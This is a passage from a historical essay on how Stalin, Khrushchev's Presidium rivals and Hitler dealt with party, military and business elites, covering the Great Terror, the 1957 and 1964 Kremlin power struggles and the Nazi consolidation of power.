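Rees found no evidence in the archives of liberal and hard-line factions or of a plot at the 1934 congress, and he concludes that the Politburo never checked or thwarted Stalin. Its minutes don't record votes or who argued for what, so a quiet refusal might not appear in them. But Stalin discussed policy frankly in his letters to Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, his two main deputies, and the letters show colleagues trying to persuade him without contradicting him.

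Stalin's colleagues fought over budgets. In 1931 he complained that Ordzhonikidze kept reopening decisions and was turning the Politburo into a rubber stamp for the ministries. He also worried that such quarrels might split his own group, so he still cared what its members thought. The evidence suggests that his colleagues could bargain over policy but not threaten his position.

Meanwhile the Politburo almost stopped meeting. Until September 1929 it had met every week.

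| Year | Formal Politburo meetings |
|---|---|
| 1932 | 47 |
| 1933 | 24 |
| 1934 | 18 |
| 1935 | 15 |
| 1936 | 9 |
| 1937 | 6, all before July |
| 1938 | 4 |
| 1939 | 2 |
| 1940 | 2 |

Between meetings, Politburo members approved decisions individually, so they could no longer see whether anyone else was hesitating, and hardly anyone dissented. Stalin bypassed the Politburo by moving real decisions to his office, where he chose whom to summon and could question junior officials without going through their chiefs.

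In *Stalin as Prime Minister*, Getty (2005) doubts that much was lost, because he thinks the Politburo had never really made decisions collectively. He may be right about its debates, but in the 1920s dozens of Central Committee members attended its sessions, and Stalin's rivals could at least object in front of them.

### How the Great Terror reached the elite

On 1 December 1934 a disaffected party member, Leonid Nikolaev, shot Kirov dead in Leningrad. Many writers have blamed Stalin, and Soviet leaders set up five commissions between 1955 and 1967 to re-examine the case. Rees finds no solid evidence that Stalin planned the murder, but plenty that he exploited it. A decree issued on the day of the murder allowed rapid trials and immediate executions in terrorism cases. The police soon arrested Zinoviev and Kamenev.

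Three public trials in Moscow followed, at which former leaders confessed to far-fetched conspiracies. Zinoviev and Kamenev were the main defendants in August 1936, Pyatakov in January 1937, and Bukharin and Rykov in March 1938. All five were shot. After a Soviet agent killed Trotsky in Mexico in 1940, Stalin had ordered the deaths of everyone else whom Lenin had assessed in the Testament.

The Central Committee was the last civilian body with the formal power to stop this. At its meeting in February and March 1937 it handed Bukharin and Rykov to the secret police, the NKVD, and later approved the expulsion of many of its own members. Members knew the victims personally, and some must have doubted the charges. But defending an accused colleague drew suspicion, and those who joined the denunciations could hope the arrests would stop before reaching them.

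The best-known figures on the purges come from Khrushchev (1956), a speech to a closed session of a party congress. Of the 139 full and candidate members whom the 1934 congress had elected to the Central Committee, the police had arrested and shot 98, or 70 per cent. They had also arrested 1,108 of the congress's 1,966 delegates. Khrushchev had taken part in the purges and wanted to blame Stalin and protect the party, but his figures are counts of named people from party records. An encyclopaedia article on the speech, *On the Cult of Personality and Its Consequences*, also gives a figure of 848 delegates executed. That figure probably comes from the party inquiry behind the speech, but it is less well sourced than Khrushchev's totals.

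Stalin also had two of his police chiefs killed. Genrikh Yagoda, who had prepared the first Moscow trial, lost his post in September 1936 and was tried with Bukharin in 1938. His successor, Nikolai Yezhov, rose almost to second-in-command and ran the terror at its height. Stalin replaced Yezhov with Lavrenty Beria in late 1938 and had Yezhov shot in 1940. Each new chief came from outside the group he had to purge and had good reason to remove his predecessor's men. The NKVD could arrest almost anyone, but its leaders could not act together against Stalin, who appointed them.

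Elites were a small minority of the dead. The "mass operations" that began in the summer of 1937 mainly hit ordinary people and led to about 1.15 million sentences and 683,000 executions, according to Whitewood.

### The purge of the Red Army

On 11 June 1937 a closed court convicted Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the deputy defence commissar, and seven other commanders of taking part in a German-backed plot, and all eight were executed within a day. Whitewood (2015), in *The Great Terror*, states that no such plot existed.

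*The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) traces all 1,864 men who received general-grade ranks in 1935 and 1936. By the end of 1939 the state had executed at least 780 of them, or 42 per cent. Another 30 died in custody or killed themselves during arrest, and up to 161 went to labour camps. At least 117 more were arrested and later released, and most of these returned to service. The paper's abstract puts the losses higher than its own counts, at almost two thirds arrested and almost half executed. The table leaves out men who died of unrelated causes before the purge and counts those later released as survivors.

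| Rank | Officers in 1936 | Executed, imprisoned or dead in custody | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Army commander | 35 | 31 | 89% |
| Corps commander | 113 | 97 | 86% |
| Division commander | 455 | 274 | 60% |
| Brigade commander | 1,236 | 566 | 46% |
| All | 1,844 | 971 | 53% |

Lower ranks suffered less. In 1937 and 1938 the army discharged about 24,000 officers of all ranks and never reinstated them, and the police arrested nearly 10,000.

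Surveillance and frequent transfers help explain why these officers did not resist, even though they commanded one of the largest armies in the world. Secret police units inside the army had their own chain of command and networks of informers. The generals had also changed posts often. In Zakharov and Sonin's data, the median posting lasted eleven months and the median tie between a commander and his immediate subordinate lasted ten, which left little time to build trust.

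The high command was divided too. Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, supported the purge and could approve arrests. HistoryNet reports that he gave Stalin a list of about 300 officers and wanted to defeat Tukhachevsky's group of modernisers. Veterans of the First Cavalry Army, the civil war unit associated with Voroshilov, were about 12 percentage points less likely to be purged than comparable officers.

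The arrests began slowly. The police arrested 11 generals in 1936, 13 in the first three months of 1937 and 15 in April, then 66 in May. On 10 May Stalin transferred Tukhachevsky to the distant Volga district. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Whitewood's history presents the demotion as a sign that Stalin was still hesitating, but the transfer also removed the army's most prominent commander from the capital shortly before his arrest.

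The sequence of arrests also weakened the lawyers' ability to resist. Arrests were supposed to require a military prosecutor's approval, but prosecutors who refused risked arrest themselves. Military judicial officers were relatively safe at first, but their arrests rose sharply in the second half of 1938. Zakharov and Sonin suggest that Stalin may have needed their cooperation early on, but no longer needed it once he had dealt with the main threats.

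### The dispute over motive

In his classic account, Robert Conquest argues that Stalin wanted to break every institution and rebuild it under his control. Quarterly Review's *Whitewashing the Great Terror* defends this view. Kotkin also regards the terror as Stalin's own work, and he attributes Stalin's suspicion more to politics than to a personality disorder. In David-Fox's summary, Kotkin describes a "structural paranoia" built into a communist state surrounded by capitalist powers.

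Khlevniuk has argued that Stalin was removing a potential fifth column, people who might help an enemy from within, before a war he expected. Harris, in his later work, puts more weight on bad information. The police extracted confessions to conspiracies, and the leadership treated those confessions as intelligence. Whitewood explains the army purge in a similar way. He thinks Stalin became convinced that there was a large conspiracy among his officers.

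J. Arch Getty's *Origins of the Great Purges* (1985) questioned how central Stalin was. It described a disorderly state in which the leaders were not fully in control and others helped drive repression. Moscow's inspectors were indeed fighting regional party bosses over their powers, and the NKVD chose most of the less prominent victims itself. Yet Stalin read interrogation transcripts, ordered torture in particular cases and chose the most prominent targets. He also ended the terror in 1938 when he decided to replace Yezhov. Pressure from below may explain why the number of victims grew so large, but it does not suggest that Stalin had lost control.

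Zakharov and Sonin tested whether Stalin was pursuing plotters he thought he had discovered. They reasoned that a ruler who knows of one plotter should arrest that plotter's associates, while a ruler who only fears a future coup should spread arrests across the network of officers to break up as many potential groups as possible. They found that the arrests were spread out, and the correlation between an officer's fate and that of his past or present superiors and subordinates never exceeded 0.06. Men who had served under the officers in the Tukhachevsky case faced a slightly higher risk only in the second quarter of 1937.

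This is good evidence against a hunt for one particular conspiracy, but much weaker evidence about what Stalin feared, because a ruler worried about unknown traitors in a coming war would also spread his arrests. Some of the patterns fit that worry. Generals who had visited Germany on official business were 13 points more likely to be victims, and ethnic Latvians had a 90 per cent risk, compared with 53 per cent for Russians. The heavier losses among senior and younger commanders fit a fear of capable rivals. Stalin may not have separated the two fears, since a general who could betray him to Germany could also overthrow him.

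### What the purge cost the army

With other characteristics held at their averages, a 40-year-old general had a 66 per cent chance of being a victim of the purge, and a 60-year-old 38 per cent. Zakharov and Sonin treat youth at a given rank as a sign of ability, because abler officers rise faster. Among the 1,107 men who were generals when Germany invaded in June 1941, the younger ones, who resembled those most likely to have been purged, were more likely to be promoted during the war. Each additional year of age lowered the chance of promotion by about 1.8 percentage points.

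The authors acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Age is also a rough measure of competence, since younger generals may have been promoted for their stamina or because they were more often at the front. Still, the result supports Egorov and Sonin's argument that able subordinates are dangerous to a dictator, and suggests that Stalin may have removed them deliberately.

Historians disagree more about how far the purge explains the army's later performance. The purged army defeated the Japanese at Khalkhin Gol, in Mongolia, in August 1939. A few months later it lost more than 100,000 dead in a badly run war against Finland, and in 1941 the Germans destroyed whole Soviet armies within weeks. The army had roughly tripled in size since 1938, so it would have been short of experienced officers even without a purge. Many units were also reorganising in June 1941, and Stalin had dismissed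 repeated warnings of the German attack.

The purge probably made the other causes of the disaster worse, though nobody can say precisely how much each cause explains. A fast-growing army needed its experienced commanders to train new ones, and many of their replacements had been promoted only because their superiors were purged. Since the police could treat any operational mistake as sabotage, officers also had reason to wait for orders and to avoid contradicting Stalin about German intentions. A study that Zakharov and Sonin cite found that soldiers from places with heavy pre-war repression were more obedient in the war but showed less initiative.

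### The new officials

Stalin could replace so many administrators because the state had been training successors. From 1928 the party sent large numbers of young workers and communists to engineering institutes, and many graduated just before the terror removed the officials above them. Alexei Kosygin finished a textile institute in 1935, was running a factory by 1937 and became minister for the textile industry in 1939, aged 34. Leonid Brezhnev, who graduated as an engineer in 1935, was a regional party secretary in 1939.

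According to Rees, the party favoured recruits with higher education after 1939, whereas it had earlier sought out workers. By 1941 the government had also split its single industrial ministry of 1932 into 22, partly to make the ministries easier to direct from the centre. This created more posts for the newcomers, but each minister controlled a smaller part of the economy than Ordzhonikidze had. The newcomers were often better educated than the people they replaced, but they had no revolutionary reputation, and many got their jobs because their predecessors had been arrested.

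## Khrushchev and the party Presidium, 1957 and 1964

The men who succeeded Stalin in March 1953 had all lived through the Great Terror, and none of them wanted another ruler who could have them shot. They sat on the Presidium, the party's name for the Politburo between 1952 and 1966. Georgy Malenkov became premier, Vyacheslav Molotov returned to the foreign ministry and Nikita Khrushchev worked in the party's central office. Lavrenty Beria ran the interior ministry, which controlled the secret police, until the others arrested him in June.

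Beria had tried hard to win over his colleagues. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022), a study of Soviet and Chinese power struggles, describes how he freed Molotov's wife from prison, forbade torture and proposed other popular reforms. His popularity made him more alarming, because he also held secret files and recordings of his colleagues.

Finding allies against Beria was dangerous. When Khrushchev went to sound out Kliment Voroshilov, Voroshilov began by loudly praising Beria, so Khrushchev kept his plan to himself. Khrushchev said that Lazar Kaganovich asked who else was involved before agreeing, though Kaganovich denied this. The plotters could not remove Beria by a vote alone, because his men guarded the Kremlin. On 26 June Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the best-known Soviet commander of the Second World War, came into a Presidium meeting with other officers and seized him.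 Party rules gave every member the right to be present when the party judged his conduct, but Beria's colleagues kept him in a military bunker while the Central Committee condemned him. A special court later sentenced him to death.

### June 1957: the Presidium loses

Khrushchev became First Secretary, the head of the party, in September 1953. He then pushed Malenkov out of the premiership in 1955 and Molotov out of the foreign ministry in 1956. On 19 May 1957 he complained about Molotov to a gathering of intellectuals, many of whom were not even party members. Anastas Mikoyan, who stayed loyal to Khrushchev, thought others on the Presidium turned against Khrushchev at this point. They also resented his hold on the KGB, the new secret police. Nikolai Bulganin, the premier, lost his temper with its chief, Ivan Serov, because Serov's reports went to Khrushchev first.

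Khrushchev's opponents challenged him at a Presidium meeting on 18 June. Mark Kramer, writing for the Cold War International History Project, counts only three of the ten other full members on Khrushchev's side: Mikoyan, Mikhail Suslov and Aleksei Kirichenko. The seven against him included Molotov, Malenkov, Kaganovich, Voroshilov and Bulganin.

Khrushchev needed time, so Mikoyan, the only one of his three voting allies present on the first day, argued that the Presidium was incomplete and dragged out the discussion. Zhukov, by now defence minister, was on army duties 65 kilometres away. Brown (2025) reports in *'She Saved Him'* that Khrushchev's opponents had arranged his absence, and gives much of the credit for the rescue to Ekaterina Furtseva, the only woman in the leadership. Early Western accounts had her contacting Zhukov and summoning Central Committee members to Moscow. Mikoyan claimed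 in his memoirs that he had saved Khrushchev, while Zhukov recalled being thanked by Khrushchev for the rescue. Nobody took official minutes between 18 and 21 June, so historians have to choose among accounts by people with a stake in the story.

On paper the Central Committee ranked above the Presidium, but it normally approved whatever the Presidium had already decided. Mikoyan saw that the outcome depended on what the Presidium put before the Central Committee. Members would have accepted Khrushchev's dismissal if it reached them as a settled decision, but they could choose a side if it reached them as an open dispute.

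Zhukov therefore used military aircraft to fly members in from the provinces. A group of fifteen to twenty, most of them from the army and the security services, demanded to join the Presidium's meeting. The Presidium kept refusing until Serov suggested to Marshal Ivan Konev that the two of them walk in uninvited. Zhukov had already told the Presidium that the army would not support removing anyone from the leadership. One of the seven, Maksim Saburov, later admitted responding with a remark about officers coming today and tanks tomorrow.

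The full Central Committee met from 22 to 29 June. Zhukov turned its attention from Khrushchev's leadership to the Great Terror, and accused Molotov and Kaganovich of authorising 38,679 executions. Kaganovich asked whether Khrushchev had also signed such papers when he ran Ukraine. The question was fair, but Khrushchev's side controlled the archives. According to a former secret policeman whom Torigian cites, Serov supplied the incriminating documents and destroyed those that would have compromised Khrushchev. The Central Committee condemned Khrushchev's opponents as an "Anti-Party Group".

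### Why Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov

Zhukov became a full member of the Presidium in June. In October Khrushchev dismissed him and sent him into retirement. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Anti-Party Group* says this was "undoubtedly" because Zhukov had come to represent a threat.

Khrushchev and Zhukov had no great quarrel over policy. But Zhukov had shown that he could decide who led the country, and his support had been conditional. During the June meetings he had proposed replacing the First Secretary with a less powerful "secretary of general issues". Afterwards he agreed with Serov that Khrushchev was too fond of giving orders. With his rivals gone, Khrushchev needed Zhukov less, and the new Presidium was solidly behind him. Zhukov did not fight for his post. His removal ended a possible threat but left Khrushchev without the man best able to rescue him again.

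### October 1964: the Presidium wins

Over the next seven years Khrushchev antagonised almost every part of the elite. *The Soviet Union under Brezhnev* singles out his treatment of the party officials who had helped to save him in 1957. He imposed term limits on them and required regular turnover in leading party bodies. In 1962 he bypassed them by splitting the party's regional organisations into agricultural and industrial halves, so incumbents kept their posts but lost half their authority to newly appointed rivals.

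He also bullied his colleagues. At a Presidium meeting in August 1964, while arguing with the deputy premier Dmitry Polyansky, he told Aleksandr Shelepin, the head of the State Control Commission, to stick a memorandum in Polyansky's nose.

Leonid Brezhnev, whose career Khrushchev had promoted for almost two decades, began plotting early in 1964 with Nikolai Podgorny, another senior party secretary. They approached colleagues privately over the following months. When Petro Shelest, the party leader in Ukraine, suggested a meeting to discuss the problems, Brezhnev replied that whoever spoke first would be the first to be thrown out. Approaching people privately was slower than holding a meeting and risked a leak, but before committing himself in front of Khrushchev, each person could learn that others would act too.

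A former security chief for Nikolai Ignatov, one of the plotters, telephoned Khrushchev's home to warn him and reached his son Sergei. In *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, Sergei recalls telling the caller to go to Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB. The caller replied that Semichastny was in the plot. The KGB was the organisation most likely to detect a conspiracy, and without warnings from it, Khrushchev depended on chance tips from people with no power to investigate. Mikoyan heard the informant out but responded by vouching for the accused as honest communists.

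According to *Khrushchev in retirement* (Medvedev, 1979), Khrushchev flew south on 2 October for a holiday near Sochi. The informant had said that Ignatov was growing agitated because Khrushchev had not yet left. Khrushchev's absence let the others meet, agree on their case and prepare the Central Committee without him dividing or frightening them. They then called him back to a Presidium that had already decided.

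The plotters of 1964 had learned from 1957. When one speech at the Presidium meeting ran on, Aleksei Kosygin interrupted to warn that the Central Committee might come and carry them all out, as had nearly happened to the earlier plotters. The Central Committee met on 14 October and removed Khrushchev from all his posts. Brezhnev became First Secretary and Kosygin became premier.

Soviet news agencies attributed Khrushchev's removal to age and ill health. In December, the CIA (1964) still had no clearly authentic account of the real charges. One surviving text is a report by Polyansky, part of which appears in the Wilson Center's *The Polyansky Report on Khrushchev's Mistakes in Foreign Policy, October 1964* (1964). In it, Polyansky accuses Khrushchev of recklessly putting missiles in Cuba in 1962, accepting humiliating American terms for their withdrawal and then presenting the defeat as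 a victory. The Wilson Center lists the report as presented to the Central Committee, but members may not have heard all of it.

Khrushchev gave up power without a fight, probably because he had little to resist with. The KGB was against him, the army was staying out, and the Central Committee, which had saved him in 1957, now opposed him. The plotters were also offering him a pension, and Torigian points to a habit among communist leaders of accepting defeat when resistance might endanger the party.

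### What had changed in seven years

| | June 1957 | October 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee | Backed Khrushchev against the Presidium | Backed the Presidium against Khrushchev |
| Army | Zhukov intervened for Khrushchev | Supported neither side |
| KGB | Serov was loyal to Khrushchev | Semichastny joined the plot |
| Preparation | Opponents relied on a Presidium majority | Plotters spent months recruiting support |
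| Khrushchev's whereabouts | Moscow | On holiday in the south |
| Reorganisations | Gave regional officials more power | Cost party officials power and security |

The Central Committee's loyalty to Khrushchev in 1957 was less certain than it looks in hindsight. Between March 1953 and February 1956 he had replaced 45 of the 84 republic and regional party secretaries who answered directly to the centre, and he had also given such officials more say over budgets and appointments. But the Central Committee also included many ministers and deputy ministers, and his plan to run industry through regional councils was about to move some of them out of Moscow. Kramer thinks Khrushchev knew the Central Committee would support him, but David Wolff, in the same bulletin, writes that the outcome was not at all certain beforehand.

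### Did party rules decide the outcome?

The party's rules gave the Central Committee the right to choose the First Secretary, so one simple explanation is that Khrushchev kept the post in 1957 and lost it in 1964 because of how the committee's members voted.

Torigian rejects this kind of explanation, along with selectorate theory's view that leaders compete to reward a known group of supporters. He argues that the rules in communist parties were ambiguous and no neutral body enforced them, so personal prestige and compromising material counted for more than policy. Rivals fought over which body would make the decision, and soldiers and policemen could choose whose orders to obey.

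The events of 1953 and 1957 largely support his view. The Central Committee had the same formal authority over Beria as over Khrushchev, yet it learned of Beria's arrest only afterwards, and Beria never got to address it. Khrushchev could appeal to it because Zhukov and Serov were willing to help. Abramova, in *The Military Factor in Internal Political Struggle in the USSR*, likewise gives Zhukov the key role.

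Khrushchev and his opponents also differed less over policy than the usual story of a reformer defeating Stalinists implies. Molotov had chaired a commission that reviewed sensitive cases of Stalin's victims. Khrushchev had denounced Stalin in 1956, but in January 1957 he publicly praised him at the Chinese embassy.

Patronage is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Flying Central Committee members to Moscow on Zhukov's aircraft would not have helped Khrushchev if they had wanted him gone, and many regional secretaries had reason to prefer him to Molotov. The threat of force brought the dispute before the Committee, but the members' own interests probably helped decide it.

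Prestige explains even less of the outcome in 1964. Brezhnev had an undistinguished war record and nothing like Zhukov's fame. He offered officials job security, and more than once promised the Central Committee that he would defend them. Coercion mattered mainly because Khrushchev was unable to use it.

Officials had put up with Khrushchev for years, so grievances alone cannot explain why he fell when he did. Torigian's *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'* (2022) uses newly available archives to argue that his removal was far from inevitable. Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures, and the plotters knew they were running a serious risk. Mikoyan came to believe that Khrushchev had provoked them by promising to bring younger people into the Presidium after his holiday. On this evidence, discontent made the Central Committee willing to accept a new leader, while fear for their posts drove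 the plotters to act, and secrecy and good timing helped them succeed.

Rules still mattered in a limited way. In 1957 Zhukov offered to arrest Khrushchev's opponents, and Suslov objected that there was no crime to charge them with. In 1964 the plotters made sure they had the Central Committee's support and held a proper vote. Khrushchev's victory over the Presidium meant that later plotters could not ignore the Central Committee, which was formally the Presidium's superior.

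### The price of losing

Beria was executed after his defeat. After 1957 Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich were moved to minor posts instead. *The Soviet Union under Brezhnev* concludes that, ironically, by sparing his rivals Khrushchev made it less risky to plot against him later.

The earlier worked example illustrates how much this could matter. The official facing a cut from 10 to 6 needed about an 87 per cent chance of success, because failure would leave him at −20. If he would lose only his position and end up at 0, he needs a chance above 60 per cent.

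The plotters of 1964 did not fully trust that losers would now be spared. When Brezhnev heard that Khrushchev might know of the plot, he wept and said that Khrushchev would shoot them all. But leniency also gave the ruler less reason to resist. A leader who expects execution has every reason to call out troops, however poor his chances, whereas Khrushchev could expect to live out his life in retirement.

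Brezhnev kept his promise of security to the wider body of officials. But over the years he sidelined or removed people who had helped him to power, among them Shelest, Podgorny and Shelepin, another leading plotter. He remained party leader until he died in 1982.

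## Hitler and Germany's conservatives, generals and industrialists, 1933 to 1944

Unlike Khrushchev and his rivals, who had made their careers inside one party, Germany's established elites did not owe their positions to Adolf Hitler or his National Socialist (Nazi) party when he became chancellor, the head of government, on 30 January 1933. The generals led an old and self-confident institution, and the industrialists had their own firms. The conservative politicians had influence with President Paul von Hindenburg, who could appoint and dismiss chancellors. Even so, by February 1938 Hitler was head of state and in direct command of the armed forces.

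### Why conservatives thought they could control him

No German government had held a parliamentary majority since 1930, so chancellors relied on the president's power to issue emergency decrees. The conservatives around Hindenburg wanted to replace parliamentary democracy with a more authoritarian system, but few people voted for them, while the Nazis won 37 per cent of the vote in July 1932.

In *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective*, Beck and Jones describe the "taming" plan of General Kurt von Schleicher, the last chancellor before Hitler. Schleicher expected that the responsibilities of office would moderate the Nazis and that their popularity would help conservatives rewrite the constitution. He was unwilling to make Hitler chancellor, but his predecessor, Franz von Papen, was willing to do so and negotiated with Hitler behind Schleicher's back from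 early January 1933.

The cabinet Papen arranged had nine conservatives, including himself as vice-chancellor, and three Nazis. Alfred Hugenberg, a media owner who led the German National People's Party, took the economics and agriculture ministries. General Werner von Blomberg became defence minister, and Time's *Hitler Into Chancellor* assured readers that Blomberg could be trusted to keep the army out of Hitler's hands. Hindenburg could still dismiss Hitler and was supreme commander of the armed forces. Papen predicted that within two months the conservatives would have "pushed Hitler so far into the corner that he'll squeak", a remark quoted by German History in Documents and Images.

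The conservatives' plan to make Hitler chancellor looked less foolish at the time than it does now, because the Nazis had lost two million votes and 34 seats in the election of November 1932. The historian Henry Turner thinks the party was close to collapse, but if he is right, the conservatives had little need to offer Hitler the chancellorship. Some historians, notably Fritz Fischer, trace his appointment to an alliance of elites that dated from before the First World War. Turner and Karl Dietrich Bracher blame a handful of men around Hindenburg. Their account explains the appointment itself better, because those men had other options. The elites' older hostility to democracy helps explain why so few people of their class objected.

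### How the plan failed

The conservatives had focused on the number of cabinet seats and given too little weight to control of the police. Of the three Nazis in the cabinet, Wilhelm Frick was national interior minister and Hermann Göring was acting interior minister of Prussia, which contained about three fifths of Germany's population. Göring replaced unsympathetic police chiefs. According to Gedenkort Papestraße's *Takeover of power by the National Socialists*, he also recruited 50,000 auxiliary policemen and openly encouraged them to use firearms against "enemies of the state". They came from the SA, the Nazi party's mass paramilitary force; the smaller and more disciplined SS; and the Stahlhelm, a conservative veterans' league.

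On 27 February an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag, the parliament building. The government called it the start of a communist uprising, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended basic rights and let the police hold people without trial. Hugenberg had been wary of calling a new election, but Hitler promised him that the cabinet would stay the same whatever the result, according to Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*. On 5 March the Nazis won 44 per cent of the vote, enough for a majority with Hugenberg's party.

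The Enabling Act followed on 23 March. It needed a two-thirds majority, and the government got one by arresting or driving out the Communist deputies and winning over the Catholic Centre Party. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. The act's text, published by California State University, Stanislaus as *Nazi Enabling Act*, allowed the cabinet to pass laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution, but left the president's rights "unaffected".

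The Enabling Act removed the conservatives' best means of restraining Hitler, though their majority in the cabinet meant they could tell themselves that it made them stronger. Hitler no longer needed Hindenburg's signature on emergency decrees, and Papen's influence had depended on his access to Hindenburg. As president, Hindenburg could still dismiss Hitler, but he was 85 and showed no wish to.

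Meanwhile, Nazi violence had spread to the conservatives' own party officials. Hugenberg resigned in late June. Papers Past's *End of Nationalists*, a news report from the time, describes his party's dissolution as an "amicable agreement" with Hitler. By mid-July the Nazi party was the only legal one.

These steps resemble the gradual power grabs in Svolik's model, except that the conservatives welcomed many of them. The first victims were Communists, Social Democrats and trade unionists, whom the conservatives already wanted to suppress. When the Nazis turned on the conservative parties, no sizeable organisation was left to help them.

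### The army's bargain over the SA

The army was still largely independent in early 1934, but the peace treaty of 1919 limited it to 100,000 men, while the SA had about three million. The SA's leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted to merge the two into a "people's army", which officers assumed he would run. He also hinted at a "second revolution", and rumours that it would redistribute property alarmed the conservatives.

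Hitler needed professional officers to build an army for the wars he had in mind, and he needed them to accept him as successor to the dying President Hindenburg. Some accounts describe an explicit deal with the generals aboard the warship *Deutschland* in April 1934. The evidence for its terms is weak, but each side soon got what it wanted.

In a speech at the University of Marburg on 17 June, Papen criticised Nazi radicalism and called for a "conservative revolution". Beck and Jones think the speech forced Hitler to act. On 30 June SS squads, with weapons and transport from the army, began arresting and shooting SA leaders, and Röhm died the next day. The squads also killed conservatives. They shot Schleicher and his wife at home, and murdered General Ferdinand von Bredow and two of Papen's associates, his press secretary and the author of the Marburg speech. At least 85 people died. Papen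 spent a few days under house arrest, left the vice-chancellorship in August and became Hitler's envoy to Austria.

Blomberg thanked Hitler publicly, even though two of the dead were generals. The officers had got rid of a rival army, but the SS now became independent of the SA and began to build its own armed units. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Accession of Hitler* (1956), when the SS launched a bitter campaign against the army that autumn, Hitler summoned party leaders and senior officers to the Berlin opera house and declared his faith in the high command. The officers came to rely on Hitler to protect them from his own followers.

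### The oath and the scandals of 1938

When Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, the cabinet had already approved a law merging his office with Hitler's, although the Enabling Act had guaranteed that the presidency would be left alone. Soldiers swore "unconditional obedience" to Hitler by name that same day. Their previous oath had been to people and fatherland. Blomberg and his aide Walther von Reichenau devised the new wording, apparently on their own initiative and in the hope of tying Hitler more closely to the army.

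Many officers later said, some no doubt sincerely, that their oath to Hitler had prevented them from acting against him. But those who had served before 1933 had also sworn loyalty to the republic's constitution, and few seem to have agonised over its destruction. The oath probably mattered most to officers who were undecided, because it gave them an honourable reason to do nothing.

In November 1937 Hitler told his senior commanders and his foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, that he intended to seize Austria and Czechoslovakia. Blomberg, Neurath and the army's commander, Werner von Fritsch, warned that this could mean war with Britain and France before Germany was ready. All three lost their posts within three months.

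Blomberg was the first to lose his post. In January 1938 he married a much younger woman, with Hitler and Göring as witnesses, and the police then found that she had a record for posing for pornographic photographs. His fellow generals wanted him removed. Göring, who hoped for Blomberg's job, also produced a file in which a blackmailer accused Fritsch of homosexual acts. The blackmailer had confused Fritsch with a retired cavalry officer called Frisch. Fritsch denied the accusation and asked for a court of honour, which cleared him in March. By then Hitler had replaced Fritsch and annexed Austria, and the verdict attracted little interest.

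Most historians think Hitler improvised and that the Blomberg scandal took him by surprise. On 4 February 1938 he abolished the war ministry, took direct command of the armed forces and set up a high command under the compliant Wilhelm Keitel. He retired about sixteen generals and transferred more than forty. This was milder than Stalin's purge of the Red Army, which was still under way. Hitler did not need to be harsher because the generals did not defend Fritsch as a group and several of them stood to be promoted.

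The new army commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, wanted a divorce but could not afford the settlement. Hitler paid it, somewhere between 80,000 and 250,000 Reichsmarks. In December 1941, with the German advance stalled outside Moscow, Hitler dismissed Brauchitsch and took command of the army himself.

### Payments to the generals

During the war, Hitler routinely gave his top generals large secret payments. *Black Marks* (Goda 2000) studies these payments because they coincided with an almost complete absence of resistance in the top ranks. *Hitler's Willing Carpetbaggers* (Scheben 2000) reviews a German book on the subject by Gerd Ueberschär and Winfried Vogel. Hitler paid the generals from a personal fund that grew from 150,000 Reichsmarks a year to 40 million by 1944.

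| Recipient | Monthly amount, Reichsmarks |
|---|---|
| Field marshal, secret allowance | 4,000 |
| Colonel general, secret allowance | 2,000 |
| First lieutenant, net pay | 230 |
| Skilled worker, average pay | 120 |

The allowance was tax-free and came on top of a field marshal's salary of about 2,200 a month, so it nearly tripled his income. Senior commanders might also get 250,000 on a major birthday. Hans-Heinrich Lammers, who ran Hitler's chancellery, told recipients to keep quiet about the money and reminded them that Hitler could stop it at any time. German monarchs had publicly rewarded commanders for particular victories, but Hitler usually paid in secret and without naming any achievement, so the money felt like a personal favour. Scheben reports no evidence that any officer refused. Erwin Rommel seems to have received nothing, though nobody knows whether he turned a gift down.

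The case of Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb suggests that Hitler's payments could change a commander's behaviour. In 1941 Leeb sent mildly critical reports about massacres of Jews in Lithuania. Hitler's adjutant told him to cooperate with the SS and asked whether he appreciated his monthly payments. Leeb made no further protest and received 250,000 Reichsmarks that September. His objection had been narrow, since he thought killing Jewish men was justified.

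The tank commander Heinz Guderian had doubted Hitler's military leadership since late 1941. In 1943 he received an estate in occupied Poland worth 1.24 million Reichsmarks, and the authorities evicted its owners. Goda found that Guderian's criticism then stopped, and resumed only after the estate fell behind Soviet lines in January 1945. The estate may have kept him quiet, but so may the important new post Hitler gave him in 1943, which brought him back from disgrace. He may have resumed his criticism in 1945 because the war was plainly lost.

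The payments cannot explain why the army accepted the murders of 1934 or Fritsch's dismissal, because most generals received nothing regular until after mid-1940. The payments also did not guarantee loyalty. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge understood what the money was for, took 250,000 in 1942 and still had dealings with the conspirators of 1944. Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben, one of the conspiracy's leaders, was on the payment list. Nearly every senior commander was paid, so there is no unpaid group to compare them with. Hitler tended to give more to generals who criticised his military decisions than to convinced Nazis, which suggests that he was buying silence from those he trusted least.

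### Industrialists: reward, capture and bypass

On 20 February 1933 about two dozen industrialists and financiers met at Göring's residence. Hitler told them that private enterprise was incompatible with democracy. Göring added that the coming election would surely be the last for ten years and probably for a hundred. Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank, then organised a campaign fund of three million Reichsmarks.

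Ferguson and Voth, in *Betting on Hitler*, measured what such links were worth. They identified 115 firms on the Berlin stock exchange whose executives or supervisory board members had given Hitler money or political support. These firms made up one in seven of those listed but more than half of the market's value. Between 10 January and 10 March 1933, their shares rose by about 7 per cent, while those of other firms rose by 0.2 per cent. The two groups had performed almost identically in the previous two months. Adjusting for size and dividends raises the gap to about 8 percentage points, and excluding firms whose only link was the February meeting lowers it to 6.5.

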